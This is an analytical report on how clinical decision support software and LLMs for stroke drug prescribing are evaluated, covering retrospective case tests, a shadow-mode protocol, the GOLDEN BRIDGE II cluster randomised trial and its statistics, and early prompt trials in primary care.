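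The guideline in the store may be out of date. Retrieval by meaning ignores dates, and two editions of a guideline are very similar, so a store that holds both may return the old one. One variant that Yan and colleagues tested takes its reasoning steps from the 2019 American guideline, which Prabhakaran and colleagues had replaced six months before Yan's paper appeared in July 2026. Yan and colleagues could hardly have avoided this, since they collected their last cases in May 2025, but a hospital that bought such a system would have to notice the outdated guideline and have it replaced. Guideline Central marks the advice for patients who arrive after 24 to 72 hours as new, so software with the old edition would probably not suggest the two drugs for them. Even the newest edition lags behind the research, because Prabhakaran and colleagues added the last studies to it in March 2025.

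The model may also invent content, which is usually called hallucination. Yan and colleagues found this in 33.6% of cases for the models alone, 20.6% with the framework and 10.9% for the best model. In one of their examples, the model picked out the relevant facts, added something false and reached the wrong treatment. An invented reason can do harm even when it doesn't affect the choice of drug, because prescribers use the reasons to decide whether to check. If the LLM writes that 72 hours of monitoring showed no AF when nobody monitored the woman, the prescriber probably won't look for a monitoring report unless the software links each statement to the entry it came from.

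## Tests against past cases and expert judgement

Researchers can test a system without risk to patients by giving it old patient records with the treatments hidden. They then compare its suggestions with the treatment given, a specialist's opinion or the patients' outcomes. The result depends a good deal on which comparison they choose and which patients they leave out.

### Real patients' records

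*GPT-4 as a Clinical Decision Support Tool in Ischemic Stroke Management* (Shmilovitch, Katson and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 100 consecutive patients from an emergency department in Haifa. All had a confirmed ischaemic stroke, and most had an NIHSS score of at least 5. GPT-4 rated from 1 to 7 whether each patient should have any treatment to reopen the artery, and rated thrombolysis and thrombectomy separately. Its answers varied from run to run, so the researchers ran each case five times and averaged the ratings. A stroke specialist who didn't know the outcomes judged the same cases. OpenAI has long since replaced this version of GPT-4, so the results are weak evidence of how current models perform, but the design is still common.

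On whether to treat at all, GPT-4's ratings had an area under the curve of 0.85 against the specialist's decisions and 0.80 against the treating doctors' decisions. With a cut-off of 4, however, GPT-4 disagreed with the treating doctors in 22 of the 100 cases. A program that always answered "treat" would have done equally well, because the doctors treated 78 patients. Against the specialist, who would have treated 74, GPT-4 did somewhat better than such a program, with 20 disagreements instead of 26.

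The specialist would have given thrombolysis to 41 patients. GPT-4 recommended it for 35 of them and for 11 others. Shmilovitch and colleagues see this as a tendency towards aggressive treatment, but the hospital's doctors also used thrombolysis more freely than the specialist would have. They gave it to 38 of the 46 patients for whom GPT-4 recommended it, including at least three of the 11 for whom the specialist would not have chosen it.

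The specialist then read GPT-4's reasons in the 20 cases of disagreement about whether to treat, and judged its answer better in three and acceptable in two more. Some of the remaining disagreements were clearly GPT-4's mistakes. In one, it attributed weakness on the right side of the body to a narrowed artery on the right side of the brain, although each half of the brain mainly controls the opposite side. Others were matters of judgement. For example, GPT-4 followed the guideline in advising against thrombectomy for a 96-year-old with a clot in a smaller artery, while the specialist would have gone ahead because similar patients had done well.

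In a preprint, *A hybrid-reasoner LLM framework toward real-world clinical decision-making support*, Yan and colleagues ran a much larger test of the framework described in the previous section. They used 1,937 cases from two Chinese hospitals and 144 published case reports. The correct answers were the treatment and the cause of stroke in the patient's record, after two senior stroke clinicians had checked the treatment against guidelines. The table gives the accuracy of the six LLMs that answered all the cases, alone and with the framework. The last row, calculated from the patient numbers, gives the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer ("standard medical therapy" for treatment, "large-artery disease" for cause).

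| | Treatment, alone | Treatment, with framework | Cause, alone | Cause, with framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 46.4% | 54.1% | 53.0% | 62.3% |
| Baichuan-M1-14B | 57.0% | 69.5% | 62.3% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.3% | 69.3% | 64.5% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.9% | 73.4% | 64.3% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-671B | 68.5% | 83.0% | 68.0% | 75.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 72.4% | 82.5% | 69.0% | 71.1% |
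| Always the commonest answer | 53% | 53% | 74% | 74% |

The framework clearly improved treatment advice. Yan and colleagues report an average relative gain of 18.9%, or about 11 percentage points. Even so, the best model was wrong about one patient in six. The results for identifying the cause of the stroke are much weaker. Even with the framework, five of the six models were right less often than a program that labelled every ischaemic stroke as large-artery disease would be. Such a program would be useless because it would never find a clot from the heart.

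Some of the gain in treatment accuracy may also come from the grading. Models using the framework chose from a fixed list, while models working alone answered in free text that an automated grader had to interpret. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the grader may have misread some of those answers. The researchers also left out patients who had refused treatment or whose treatment had not followed the guidelines, so the cases were tidier than those in a real emergency department.

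Yan and colleagues also had 12 doctors judge 161 new cases, some with DeepSeek-R1's advice and some without. The doctors chose the same treatment as the hospital's multidisciplinary team in 88.6% of decisions with the advice and 73.1% without it. Junior doctors from outside stroke medicine improved most, from 60.0% to 84.6%. These figures combine cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong, so they don't show how often it misled a doctor.

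Yan and colleagues write that a single doctor judged each case in this experiment, but 161 judgements could not give a result as precise as the one they report (an odds ratio of 2.86, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.27 to 3.60). That precision would need roughly 2,000 judgements, about as many as 12 doctors would make if each judged every case.

Good results in one group of patients may not carry over to another. The Chinese model that distinguished bleeding from blockage without an error was less accurate on a drug decision, identifying which patients were eligible for thrombolysis. Song and colleagues (2025) report that its accuracy on this task was 89.4% in the validation data, but only 60% and 80% in two other groups.

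### Invented cases

Researchers who write their own cases know which errors the cases contain. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 91 prescribing errors planted in the charts of 40 fictional patients. The cases covered 16 specialties, including neurology, and the researchers adapted the errors from a Singapore hospital's records. A panel of experienced pharmacists and physicians decided what counted as an error and how much harm it could do. Six other pharmacists then reviewed some cases without a model's help and others with the output of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced.

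The pharmacists found 61% of the errors with the LLM and 46% without it. The differences between the pharmacists alone, the LLM alone and the two together were not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so this isn't firm evidence of an improvement, despite the paper's title. For errors that could cause serious harm, the pharmacists' accuracy with the LLM was 66%, about one and a half times their accuracy without it. For wrong dosing, their accuracy fell from 52% without the LLM to 43% with it.

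With so few pharmacists, the drop in dosing accuracy could be due to chance. But Ong and colleagues point out that dosing varies between regions and that the model had learned from general text, not from curated drug references. Adding the hospital's dosing guidelines through retrieval helped the other four models they tested but not Claude (51% without retrieval, 49% with it). Claude on its own also raised many false alarms, as only about a third of the problems it reported were on the panel's list.

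A regional difference in dosing caused some of the worst errors in a test of newer models. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (Masuda, Yatsushiro and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on ten invented cases, nine models in October 2025 and nine in June 2026. A neurosurgeon played the patient, and the model had to ask questions and then propose tests and treatments one at a time. The same neurosurgeon scored the conversations, knowing which model was which. The researchers decided in advance that a model could safely support stroke care if it scored at least 80% and made no critical mistake, meaning one that could directly threaten the patient's life.

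Only Claude Fable 5 (87.4%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (80.3%) met this standard. GPT-5.5 made no critical mistake but scored 75.5%. The models tested in 2025 averaged 48.7%. Those tested in 2026 averaged 69.5%, but three of them still made a critical mistake.

Eleven models made 17 critical mistakes, nine of them in the case of a man who had arrived early enough for thrombolysis. Four models recommended alteplase without confirming his laboratory results, and one recommended it without checking his blood sugar, though very low blood sugar can mimic a stroke. Another four chose the Western dose of 0.9 mg per kilogram. Japan uses 0.6 mg per kilogram, so the dose expected in the United States was counted as a life-threatening mistake in Kagoshima. Two of these four models were from the 2026 round.

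Ten cases are too few to show that a model is safe. A model that makes a critical mistake in a quarter of such cases would still have about a 6% chance of making none in ten cases.

### Comparing outcomes instead of decisions

Agreement with doctors is a poor test of software that is meant to choose better than they do. Researchers instead have to estimate how patients would have fared under the software's choices, and the confounding described in the previous section can make the estimates show a benefit that doesn't exist. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) gives a detailed example involving the drugs that stroke patients take home.

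Rhee trained reinforcement learning programs on the records of 44,894 patients in a registry of 20 Korean hospitals. The programs chose among six options, such as two antiplatelet drugs or an anticoagulant with a statin, and the reward depended mainly on the Rankin score after three months. On a standard evaluation method, the main program did slightly better than the doctors, by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). When Rhee also penalised deterioration in the first three days, the advantage rose to 0.0101 and the evidence for it looked very strong (p = 0.0002).

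But a patient's Rankin score after three months depends heavily on how ill the patient was on arrival. Rhee trained another model to predict the score from facts known before treatment, and that model accounted for 70% of the variation in scores. Rhee then rewarded the program only for the difference between the actual and predicted scores. After Rhee corrected the deterioration penalty in the same way, the advantage shrank to 0.0025, too small to distinguish from zero (p = 0.291). The original advantage was already tiny, since one Rankin point is worth about 0.17 on this scale.

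A less careful evaluation that relied directly on the programs' own Q values would have been far more misleading. When Rhee tried this, the estimates were 5 to 131 times as high as those from the standard method. Three much-cited studies that claimed improvements over physicians in other areas of medicine did not report the check that revealed this problem. The Korean doctors' records give no good evidence that the program would have chosen better drugs, though this does not prove that the doctors chose the best ones.

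### Shadow mode

A system in shadow mode makes recommendations for patients as they arrive, but the treating doctors don't see its output. It has to work with what is known at the time, whereas old records usually contain information that someone filled in or corrected later. Because nobody acts on the system's advice, the advice can't influence the treatment or outcome that researchers later compare it with.

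In *Real-time prospective (shadow mode) validation of an AI-based clinical decision support system*, Rubiera, Bendszus and colleagues (2026) describe the plan for a study called VALIDATE. It is meant to include 200 patients at three stroke centres, in Barcelona, Heidelberg and Jerusalem. A researcher accompanies the emergency team and enters each patient's data into an app. The software then predicts the patient's Rankin score at three months under four strategies: thrombolysis, thrombectomy, both or neither. It makes these predictions first from the clinical data, then after a plain CT scan, and again after a scan of the arteries. The doctors treat the patient as usual, and staff who don't know the predictions assess the actual Rankin score three months later.

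The main aim is to find out whether the software is fast enough for emergency care. The researchers want a prediction within 25 minutes of arrival in at least half the patients. Even that could be late, since they estimate that treatment starts about 30 minutes after arrival. The software must meet this target and several others, including an area under the curve of at least 0.75, before they proceed to a trial in which doctors see the predictions.

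According to the protocol, published in October 2026, the results are still to be published. Enrolment began in July 2024 and was planned to last 18 months.

When results appear, they will cover only part of what the software predicts. Suppose it gives a woman a 55% chance of independence with thrombolysis and 40% without, and her doctors give the drug. With enough similar patients, researchers can check whether about 55% of those treated became independent. They can't observe how the same patients would have fared without the drug, so they can't test the 15-point difference that is the reason for recommending it. Confounding again rules out a simple comparison with patients whose doctors withheld the drug.

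### What agreement with experts leaves out

Experts disagree about treatment as well as about the cause of a stroke. In Haifa, the specialist and the treating doctors chose exactly the same treatment for only 61 of the 100 patients (kappa 0.51). Software that copied the specialist perfectly would have been marked wrong for the other 39 if it were judged against the treating doctors' choices. Rhee reports that the drugs prescribed at discharge for the same type of stroke also varied substantially between the Korean hospitals, so a program's score could depend on which hospital's prescriptions it was compared with.

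Asking more experts makes the standard more consistent but doesn't guarantee that it is right. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), a test of second opinions from LLMs, cites research on human second opinions in which it was not always possible to tell which doctor was more accurate.

Past practice can also be wrong in ways nobody knew at the time. Yan and colleagues' oldest cases date from January 2018, before the recent trials that found a benefit from thrombectomy in patients with a large predicted core. Scoring a program against these older cases could penalize it for recommending thrombectomy to such a patient, which later evidence supports, and reward it for repeating the older practice.

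An average score can also hide dangerous errors. In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Vascular Surgery Cases*, GPT-5, Gemini and Claude had similar average scores on 42 invented cases (86.5%, 83.5% and 88.0%), but GPT-5's plans were unsafe in five cases, Gemini's in ten and Claude's in three.

If two systems each make 1,000 suggestions and agree with specialists on 950, both are 95% accurate, even if one makes far more dangerous errors. System A's 50 errors might all be suggestions of clopidogrel for long-term prevention in patients for whom the specialists slightly preferred aspirin. Either drug would do, so these errors would hardly affect anyone. System B's 50 errors might all be suggestions of apixaban for patients with AF who have just had a brain bleed, which could kill them. Even if System A made twice as many errors of the same kind, lowering its accuracy to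 90%, it would still be much safer than System B.

Many studies would miss System B's fault. It could have scored perfectly in the Haifa study, where every patient had an ischaemic stroke. VALIDATE excludes patients once a scan shows bleeding, so it would miss the fault too. To find such errors, researchers have to include the patients for whom a wrong drug is most dangerous and report errors by severity. Masuda and colleagues did both, and three of their ten cases were brain haemorrhages.

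The harm System B would do also depends on the prescriber. A neurologist who has just seen blood on the scan would probably reject apixaban at once, but she might well approve a slightly wrong dose of the right drug. Most of these tests involve no prescriber, and finding out how prescribers react to wrong advice requires experiments that deliberately give them some.

Sound advice may also have little effect on what clinicians prescribe. In the trial described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts reviewed 1,000 warnings from an LLM and rated about 92% of them as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. But the researchers found no evidence that correct antibiotic use or incorrect malaria prescribing differed between clinicians with the system and those without it.

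## The GOLDEN BRIDGE II hospital trial in China

Prescribing can stay the same even when experts approve of the software's advice, so a stronger test is to give the software to some hospitals and not others, then compare patients' outcomes. A team at Beijing Tiantan Hospital did this for ischaemic stroke in the GOLDEN BRIDGE II trial. *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports the results for 21,603 patients in 77 Chinese hospitals. Within three months, 2.9% of patients in the hospitals with the software had a new vascular event (a stroke, a heart attack or a death from vascular disease), compared with 3.9% in the other hospitals.

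The trial is fairly strong evidence that the whole package helped, including the software and its training. It is much harder to establish that the drug suggestions were the reason, and the main results can't show how doctors handled wrong suggestions.

### What the hospitals received

*An AI-Based CDSS for Integrated Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke*, a copy of the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, lists the software's four functions: it marks fresh damage on an MRI scan, assigns the stroke to a cause, shows alerts and guideline advice on early treatment, and recommends ways to prevent another stroke. *Rationale and design of the GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the treatment recommendations as guideline-based, so the software doesn't seem to have learned its drug choices from past patients' outcomes. Enrolment began in January 2021,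 almost two years before the release of ChatGPT, and the results may not apply to advice written by an LLM.

The Tiantan group has also published a model that measures stroke damage on MRI. In *Infarct volume versus NIHSS score for ischemic and bleeding risk stratification*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a U-Net, a neural network that labels each small element of a scan as damaged or not, and the damaged elements are added up to give a volume in millilitres. The model's median Dice score was 0.91. Dice is twice the overlap between two markings divided by their combined size, and 1 is a perfect match. Chen and colleagues don't say that the trial hospitals used this model, so the score is only a rough guide to how well the trial's software analysed scans.

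Knowing the volume of damage could in principle help clinicians choose a drug. In the trial, patients with more damage had more recurrent ischaemic strokes and also more bleeding. But a drug that prevents clots lowers the risk of ischaemic stroke and raises the risk of bleeding, and Chen and colleagues want a prospective study before anyone uses the volume to choose antiplatelet drugs.

Neurologists in the software hospitals trained on the system before the trial, and NeurologyLive reports that they also used it intensively for a two-week transition phase before enrolling patients. The control hospitals continued their usual care. The software gave alerts and recommendations, but a doctor still had to order the drug. The registration doesn't specify how easily a doctor could dismiss an alert, or whether a doctor who disagreed had to give a reason. These details can matter a lot, because accepting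 a suggestion takes less effort than writing a justification for rejecting it.

Participating hospitals needed an emergency department, a neurology ward, an MRI scanner and at least 20 patients with suspected ischaemic stroke a month. The researchers excluded rural hospitals and those in the lowest of China's three grades. Patients had to be 18 to 90 years old, to have arrived within seven days of their first symptoms, and to have a fresh ischaemic stroke visible on MRI. Their strokes were mostly mild, with a median NIHSS score of 3 among the 14,949 trial patients whom Chen and colleagues analysed.

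The trial therefore left out several of the most dangerous drug decisions. It excluded patients with a brain haemorrhage and did not test advice on reopening the artery. In NeuroNews' *AI-based decision support system helps improve post-stroke vascular outcomes at three months*, a report from a 2024 conference, lead investigator Zixiao Li says he hopes to add such advice. A neurologist who rated Zhang and colleagues' paper for JournalWise, a service of the American College of Physicians, saw the trial as one of preventing further strokes, not of emergency treatment.

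### Fewer vascular events

The table gives the main results. A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in two groups, so 0.74 means the rate of events was 26% lower with the software. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | With the software | Usual care | Adjusted comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| New vascular event within 3 months | 320 of 11,054 (2.9%) | 416 of 10,549 (3.9%) | Hazard ratio 0.74 (0.58 to 0.93) |
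| New vascular event within 12 months | 440 of 11,054 (4.0%) | 576 of 10,549 (5.5%) | Hazard ratio 0.73 (0.56 to 0.95) |
| Recommended care given | 77,049 of 84,276 (91.4%) | 70,794 of 78,834 (89.8%) | Odds ratio 1.21 (1.17 to 1.26) |

The number needed to treat is the number of patients a hospital would have to treat with the software to prevent one event. It is 1 divided by the difference between the two rates. Without any adjustment for differences between the groups, this gives:

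3 months: 1 ÷ (0.0394 − 0.0289) ≈ 95

12 months: 1 ÷ (0.0546 − 0.0398) ≈ 68

That would be a worthwhile benefit for software that runs on every patient. The benefit persisted between these two time points, with a hazard ratio of 0.71 at six months, according to the news summary in oc1dean's blog post *Stroke Support System Linked to Fewer Vascular Events* (2026).

Most of the vascular events in the trial were probably ischaemic strokes. Chen and colleagues counted 504 recurrent ischaemic strokes within 90 days among their 14,949 patients (3.4%), and 3.4% of patients in the whole trial had a vascular event of any kind within three months. If the software prevented events, it must have done so mainly by preventing new clots in the brain, which is the purpose of antiplatelet drugs, anticoagulants and statins.

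Those drugs can also cause bleeding. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in bleeding between the groups, but the trial could have missed some cases. According to Chen and colleagues, it had no systematic check for haemorrhagic transformation, in which blood leaks into tissue damaged by the stroke. Starting an anticoagulant too early could cause this kind of bleeding, and a small leak may produce no symptoms that would prompt another scan.

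### Why the number of hospitals matters

GOLDEN BRIDGE II was a cluster randomised trial, so the researchers randomly assigned whole hospitals, not individual patients, to the software or to usual care. If they had randomised patients, the same neurologist would have treated some with the software and some without it. She would have applied what she learned from the software to the patients treated without it, making the two groups more alike.

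The drawback is that patients in one hospital resemble each other. They share doctors, a scanner, a local population and often the same outpatient clinics. Another patient from a hospital that has already enrolled 280 therefore adds less information than a patient from a new hospital. Statisticians express the resemblance as the intracluster correlation, ρ, the share of the total variation in outcomes that lies between hospitals. If σ² is the variance among patients, the average outcome of m patients in one hospital has the variance

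(σ² ÷ m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If patients were independent, the variance of a hospital's mean outcome would be σ² ÷ m. The extra factor, called the design effect, comes from the covariance, ρσ², between each patient and each of the other m − 1. If ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and the variance is the same as for independent patients. If ρ is 1, all patients in a hospital have the same outcome, the design effect is m, and the hospital counts as a single observation.

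With 21,603 patients in 77 hospitals, m averages about 281. A value of 0.005 for ρ, chosen here as an illustration, means that only half a percent of the variation lies between hospitals. Even so, the design effect is

1 + (281 − 1) × 0.005 = 2.4

The trial would then be as precise as one with about 9,000 independent patients. An analysis that ignored the grouping of patients by hospital would overstate the strength of the evidence.

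Zhang and colleagues accounted for the clustering of patients within hospitals in their main result. With 320 and 416 events, treating all patients as independent would give an interval for the hazard ratio of about 0.64 to 0.86. Their published interval, 0.58 to 0.93, is about 1.6 times as wide on the logarithmic scale used for such intervals, which implies a design effect of about 2.6, close to the one in the illustration. They also compared the groups hospital by hospital and found a difference of 1 percentage point, with an interval from 0.4 to 2 points, so the number needed to treat could be between 50 and 250.

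The interval for care quality is probably much too narrow. It is almost exactly as wide as the interval of 1.17 to 1.25 that would result if all 163,110 occasions for recommended care were independent, but doctors in the same hospital tend to omit the same things. The software may therefore have improved care by noticeably more or less than 1.6 points.

Randomising only 77 hospitals also makes chance differences between the groups more likely. The hospitals with the software might, for example, have had better outpatient clinics from the start. The researchers reduced this risk by balancing the groups for hospital grade and region (eastern, central or western China). BMJ Group notes in its press release that the analysis also took account of patients' age, medication history and lifestyle. It can't have adjusted for unmeasured differences, and the researchers acknowledge that differences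 in care patterns and later outpatient care might have affected the results.

### Deaths and disability

In May 2025, the team presented the trial at a European stroke conference and claimed that the software also reduced deaths. NeuroNews' *AI-based clinical decision support system reduces new vascular events and mortality* (2025) reports that after six months, 2% of patients in the software hospitals had died, compared with 2.3% in the others (hazard ratio 0.78, p = 0.007). After a year, the figures were 3% and 3.5% (hazard ratio 0.77, p < 0.001). The BMJ paper, published ten months later, reported no significant difference in deaths. Neither its abstract nor BMJ Group's press release explains the change.

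There were already reasons to doubt the earlier claim. The unadjusted percentages at six months give a ratio of 0.87, a 13% reduction, so much of the reported 22% reduction came from adjusting for differences between the groups. The p-value of 0.007 is also about what one gets from these figures by treating every patient as independent. With a design effect of 2.6, the same as for vascular events, it would rise to about 0.1. The 12-month result would still be significant, with a p-value of about 0.03, so clustering alone may not explain the difference between the two reports.

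The same conference report gave a hazard ratio of 0.71 for vascular events at three months (p < 0.001). The other versions agree more closely with the BMJ paper. American Heart Association's *GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (2024), a summary from the first presentation, has slightly different patient counts and a hazard ratio of 0.74, while NeurologyLive gives 0.75 from the same meeting. The main finding is therefore consistent across the reports, but the claim about deaths comes from a single conference presentation, and the full publication didn't confirm it.

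Nearly all patients (21,579) completed three months of follow-up. NeuroNews reports that 20,231 completed the full year, which is 93.6% of those enrolled, although its article gives the figure as 95.7%. The 1,372 patients without complete follow-up outnumber the 1,016 who had a vascular event during the year. If events were more common among the missing patients in one group than in the other, the 12-month results could be misleading, so the three-month results are more reliable.

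The disability result is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in the share of patients who needed help or had died (a Rankin score of 3 to 6). An emergency physician who rated the paper for JournalWise called it "slightly anomalous" that vascular events fell and disability did not. But a fall in disability might have been too small to detect. If the software prevented an event in one patient in 95, and half of those events would have been disabling, disability would fall by only about half a percentage point.

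The figures from 2024 are more troubling, because death or disability may have been more common in the hospitals with the software. NeurologyLive reports rates of 11.8% and 9.6% at three months, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.24 (0.97 to 1.59). The article doesn't label the two groups here, but everywhere else it puts the software group first. If it does so here too, the rate was 2.2 points higher with the software, a difference twice as large as the one in vascular events and in the opposite direction. This could well be due to chance, or to the software hospitals having enrolled patients with worse strokes. Still, anyone who claims that the software improved patients' lives overall needs to explain it.

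### Whether better care can explain the result

Whether better care caused the fall in vascular events in the trial is in question. The usual account is that the software reminded doctors of the guidelines, doctors gave more of the recommended treatments, and patients had fewer strokes as a result. Christopher Yi, an American vascular surgeon, takes this view in Svetat na Zdraveto's *AI система може да намали риска от повторен инсулт с 27%*, a Bulgarian news report. He argues that the fall in vascular events proves that the gains in care quality are clinically real, but this assumes that the better care caused the fall.

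The researchers measured care quality with 13 items, eight at the start of the hospital stay and five at discharge. They divided the number of items that patients received by the number for which they were eligible, so the 91.4% is a share of treatments and checks, not of patients. Svetat na Zdraveto reports improvements in the use of two antiplatelet drugs, anticoagulants for AF, tests for swallowing problems and the prevention of clots in the legs, but gives no figures. The combined score can't show how much each of these improved, because it gives a swallowing test the same weight as an anticoagulant.

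The trial's figures allow a rough check on whether the improvement in care was large enough to explain the lower rate of vascular events. Patients in the software hospitals were eligible for 84,276 items of care and received 77,049. At the control hospitals' rate of 89.8%, they would have received about 75,681, so the software hospitals provided 1,368 extra items, or about one for every eight patients. At the control hospitals' rate of vascular events, these patients would have had 436 events instead of 320. For the extra care to explain the whole difference of 116 events, about every 12 extra items would have to prevent one event.

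Few treatments work that well in three months. In the POINT trial, adding clopidogrel to aspirin prevented about one event for every 67 patients over 90 days. If each of the 1,368 extra items had been as effective as clopidogrel was in POINT, they would have prevented about 20 events. That estimate is probably too high, since some of the items were swallowing tests, which mainly prevent pneumonia. To prevent 116 events at the same rate, the software would have needed to eliminate about nine in ten of the omissions that usual care would have left, but it eliminated about one in six.

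One possible explanation is that the software improved care in ways that the 13 items don't capture. The score may count a patient as treated even if the drug came on the fourth day instead of the first, or the dose was wrong. Better classification of stroke causes could also have led doctors to look for AF or treat a narrowed artery. But the score could also exaggerate the improvement, because a reminder may lead staff to record a swallowing test they would have done anyway.

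The true effect on events may also be smaller than 26%. The confidence interval extends down to a 7% reduction, which would mean about 30 events prevented instead of 116, and the measured improvement in care could plausibly explain 20 of those 30. Li and colleagues had planned the trial around a 26% reduction and needed 21,689 patients to detect it. The match between the planned and observed figures is probably a coincidence and doesn't make 26% more likely to be right. A hospital that buys such software should expect a benefit, but it would be unwise to count on preventing a quarter of vascular events.

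Between three and 12 months, another 120 patients had an event in the software hospitals and 160 in the others. The rate in the software hospitals was still more than a quarter lower, long after most patients had gone home. Three weeks of a second antiplatelet drug could hardly have such a lasting effect. Drugs that patients keep taking, such as statins and anticoagulants, could explain it, but so could better outpatient care around the software hospitals, unrelated to the software.

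### Training, enrolment and funding

The intervention, which Li and colleagues call "multifaceted", combined scan analysis, cause classification, alerts, treatment advice and training. The trial compared the whole package with usual care, so the results can't show which parts worked. The scan analysis might have contributed nothing, or the two weeks of preparation might have produced much of the effect by making neurologists think harder about guidelines.

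A trial in kidney disease shows why the training could matter. HealthDay's *Clinical Decision Support System Does Not Improve CKD Outcomes* (2026) describes how Xizi Zheng and colleagues in Beijing randomised 30 primary care centres with 3,390 patients. Kidney specialists trained the doctors in both groups, and one group also got software in its electronic records. After six months, the share of patients with a recorded diagnosis had risen by 21.4 percentage points with the software and 27.9 points without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Use of two types of drug improved similarly in both groups, so with equal training the researchers detected no added benefit from the software.

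A reminder may be more useful to a neurologist who has to make several drug decisions within days than to a primary care clinician treating kidney disease. Still, the kidney trial had the kind of control group that GOLDEN BRIDGE II lacked. *Strategies for specialty training of healthcare professionals in low-resource settings*, a systematic review, describes an earlier Chinese stroke trial that suggests what a fuller programme without the software could look like. In that trial, 20 of 40 hospitals got a two-day workshop, written treatment pathways, a full-time quality coordinator and regular feedback on their performance. Comparing hospitals that had such a programme with hospitals that had the same programme plus the software would show what the software contributes.

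The trial was also open-label, so doctors knew which group their hospital was in. This was unavoidable, because doctors know when they are using decision support software. But the staff who enrolled patients could also know the group, and each patient or a relative had to consent. Doctors in the software hospitals might have been keener to enrol certain patients. The software hospitals enrolled an average of 291 patients each and the control hospitals 270, which does not suggest a large difference in numbers, though a difference in the kind of patient would matter more.

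Knowing which group a patient was in can also affect whether an assessor counts an event. A patient who reports a few hours of numbness may or may not have had another stroke, and an assessor who expects the software to work might be slower to call it one. The registration lists the trial as single-blind but doesn't specify who was blinded. If the assessors were, this risk is much smaller. Death is the outcome least open to such judgement, and the BMJ paper found no significant difference in deaths between the groups.

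One of the six funders was a company, Beijing Ande Yizhi Technology, and the others were Chinese public bodies and programmes. Company money doesn't make a result wrong, and Li and colleagues published their choice of main outcome before anyone presented the results, which made it harder to switch to a more favourable one. Some of the researchers' claims go further than their data. In BMJ Group's press release, they credit the system with "lower cost and greater sustainability", but according to the summary that oc1dean reposted, they did not analyse hospital costs or length of stay. In 2024, Li said that it was still unclear whether the improvements would last, and that the system might need constant updates as guidelines change.

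Zhang and colleagues also recommend the system particularly for regions with few resources. This is reasonable, since software should help most where specialists are scarce and omissions are common. But the trial excluded rural hospitals and required participating hospitals to have an MRI scanner, and its control hospitals already provided nine in ten of the recommended items. A poorer hospital would gain more from reminders but might have fewer people who could recognise a wrong suggestion. JournalWise's raters thought a well-resourced hospital in the United States might gain less.

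### What the results leave open about prescribers

The outcomes listed in Zhang and colleagues' abstract do not include how often doctors accepted, changed or rejected a suggestion, or how often the software was wrong. The results still include any harm from wrong suggestions. For example, a patient who had a second stroke because the software missed her AF would be one of the 320. If the effect is real, the system prevented more vascular events than its mistakes caused, at least in patients like these.

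But outcomes like these can't measure automation bias. Suppose that neurologists working alone choose the right type of drug for 90 of 100 patients, and that the software is right for 95. If the neurologists in one hospital accept every suggestion without checking it, 95 patients get the right drug. If the neurologists in another hospital check every suggestion and catch three of the five errors, 98 patients get the right drug. Both hospitals improve on 90, so both would help the trial succeed.

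The difference would appear only when the software got worse. If a faulty update reduced its accuracy to 80%, the first hospital would give the right drug to 80 patients in 100, fewer than before it had the software. The second would still catch many of the errors. A real hospital would need to record each suggestion next to the doctor's order and have specialists check a sample to know which of the two it resembles.

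## How often prescribers follow or override suggestions

Several other trials show in more detail than GOLDEN BRIDGE II how prescribers respond to on-screen advice. Those on stroke prevention are fairly old and tested systems that used fixed rules. The most detailed recent records come from primary care clinics in Kenya, where an LLM checked clinicians' work. Few patients there were over 55 or had heart disease, so these records are a better guide to how busy clinicians treat advice than to what would happen on a stroke ward.

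### Early prompts for stroke prevention

PRISM, a cluster randomised trial published in 2003, tested software that helped doctors choose long-term antiplatelet or anticoagulant treatment after an ischaemic stroke. *The Role of Decision Support System (DSS) in Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease*, a systematic review by Anchala, Pinto and colleagues (2012), reports at most a small effect. The main measure seems to have been how far each prescription was estimated to lower the patient's risk of another vascular event. Such estimates can't show whether anyone avoided a stroke. The average estimated reduction was 2.7 percentage points larger with the software (confidence interval −0.3 to 5.7), and the odds of getting the best treatment were about a third higher, but both differences could have been due to chance. PRISM had 1,952 patients, but the review's figures for women imply that only about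 680 of them took part in the phase that compared the two groups.

*Effectiveness and usage of a decision support system to improve stroke prevention* (Arts, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2017) reports a Dutch trial of prompts designed not to interrupt GPs. The software looked for patients with AF whose treatment didn't match the national guideline, which recommended an anticoagulant at a CHA2DS2-VASc score of 2 or more. It then showed a title of one to three words in a small window, and the GP had to click on it to read the advice. The researchers randomised GP practices to no prompts, prompts that GPs could decline freely, or prompts that they could decline only by typing a reason. The analysis covered 781 patients and 39 GPs.

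Over 240 working days, the prompt appeared 3,848 times. GPs opened it 188 times (5%) and answered it 76 times, accepting the advice 32 times and declining it 44 times. They accepted 42% of the suggestions they answered, but less than 1% of those that appeared. Accepting a suggestion did not create a prescription, because the button changed nothing in the patient's record.

During the trial, the share of patients whose treatment matched the guideline rose from 50% to 55% in the practices with prompts and from 42% to 50% in the control practices. The difference between the groups at the end was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), and the control practices improved more. The researchers did not compare rates of stroke. They attribute the result mainly to low use of the prompts, and list lack of time and too many notifications among the reasons. Each GP saw the AF prompt only about once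 every two working days, but it appeared in the same window as prompts from another trial.

GPs who had to give a reason for declining the advice declined it only five times. In four cases, the reason was either that the software had failed to detect the patient's warfarin or something unrelated to the guideline. A GP who declined because the patient was already taking warfarin was right, but a simple count would record the decision as a failure to follow advice.

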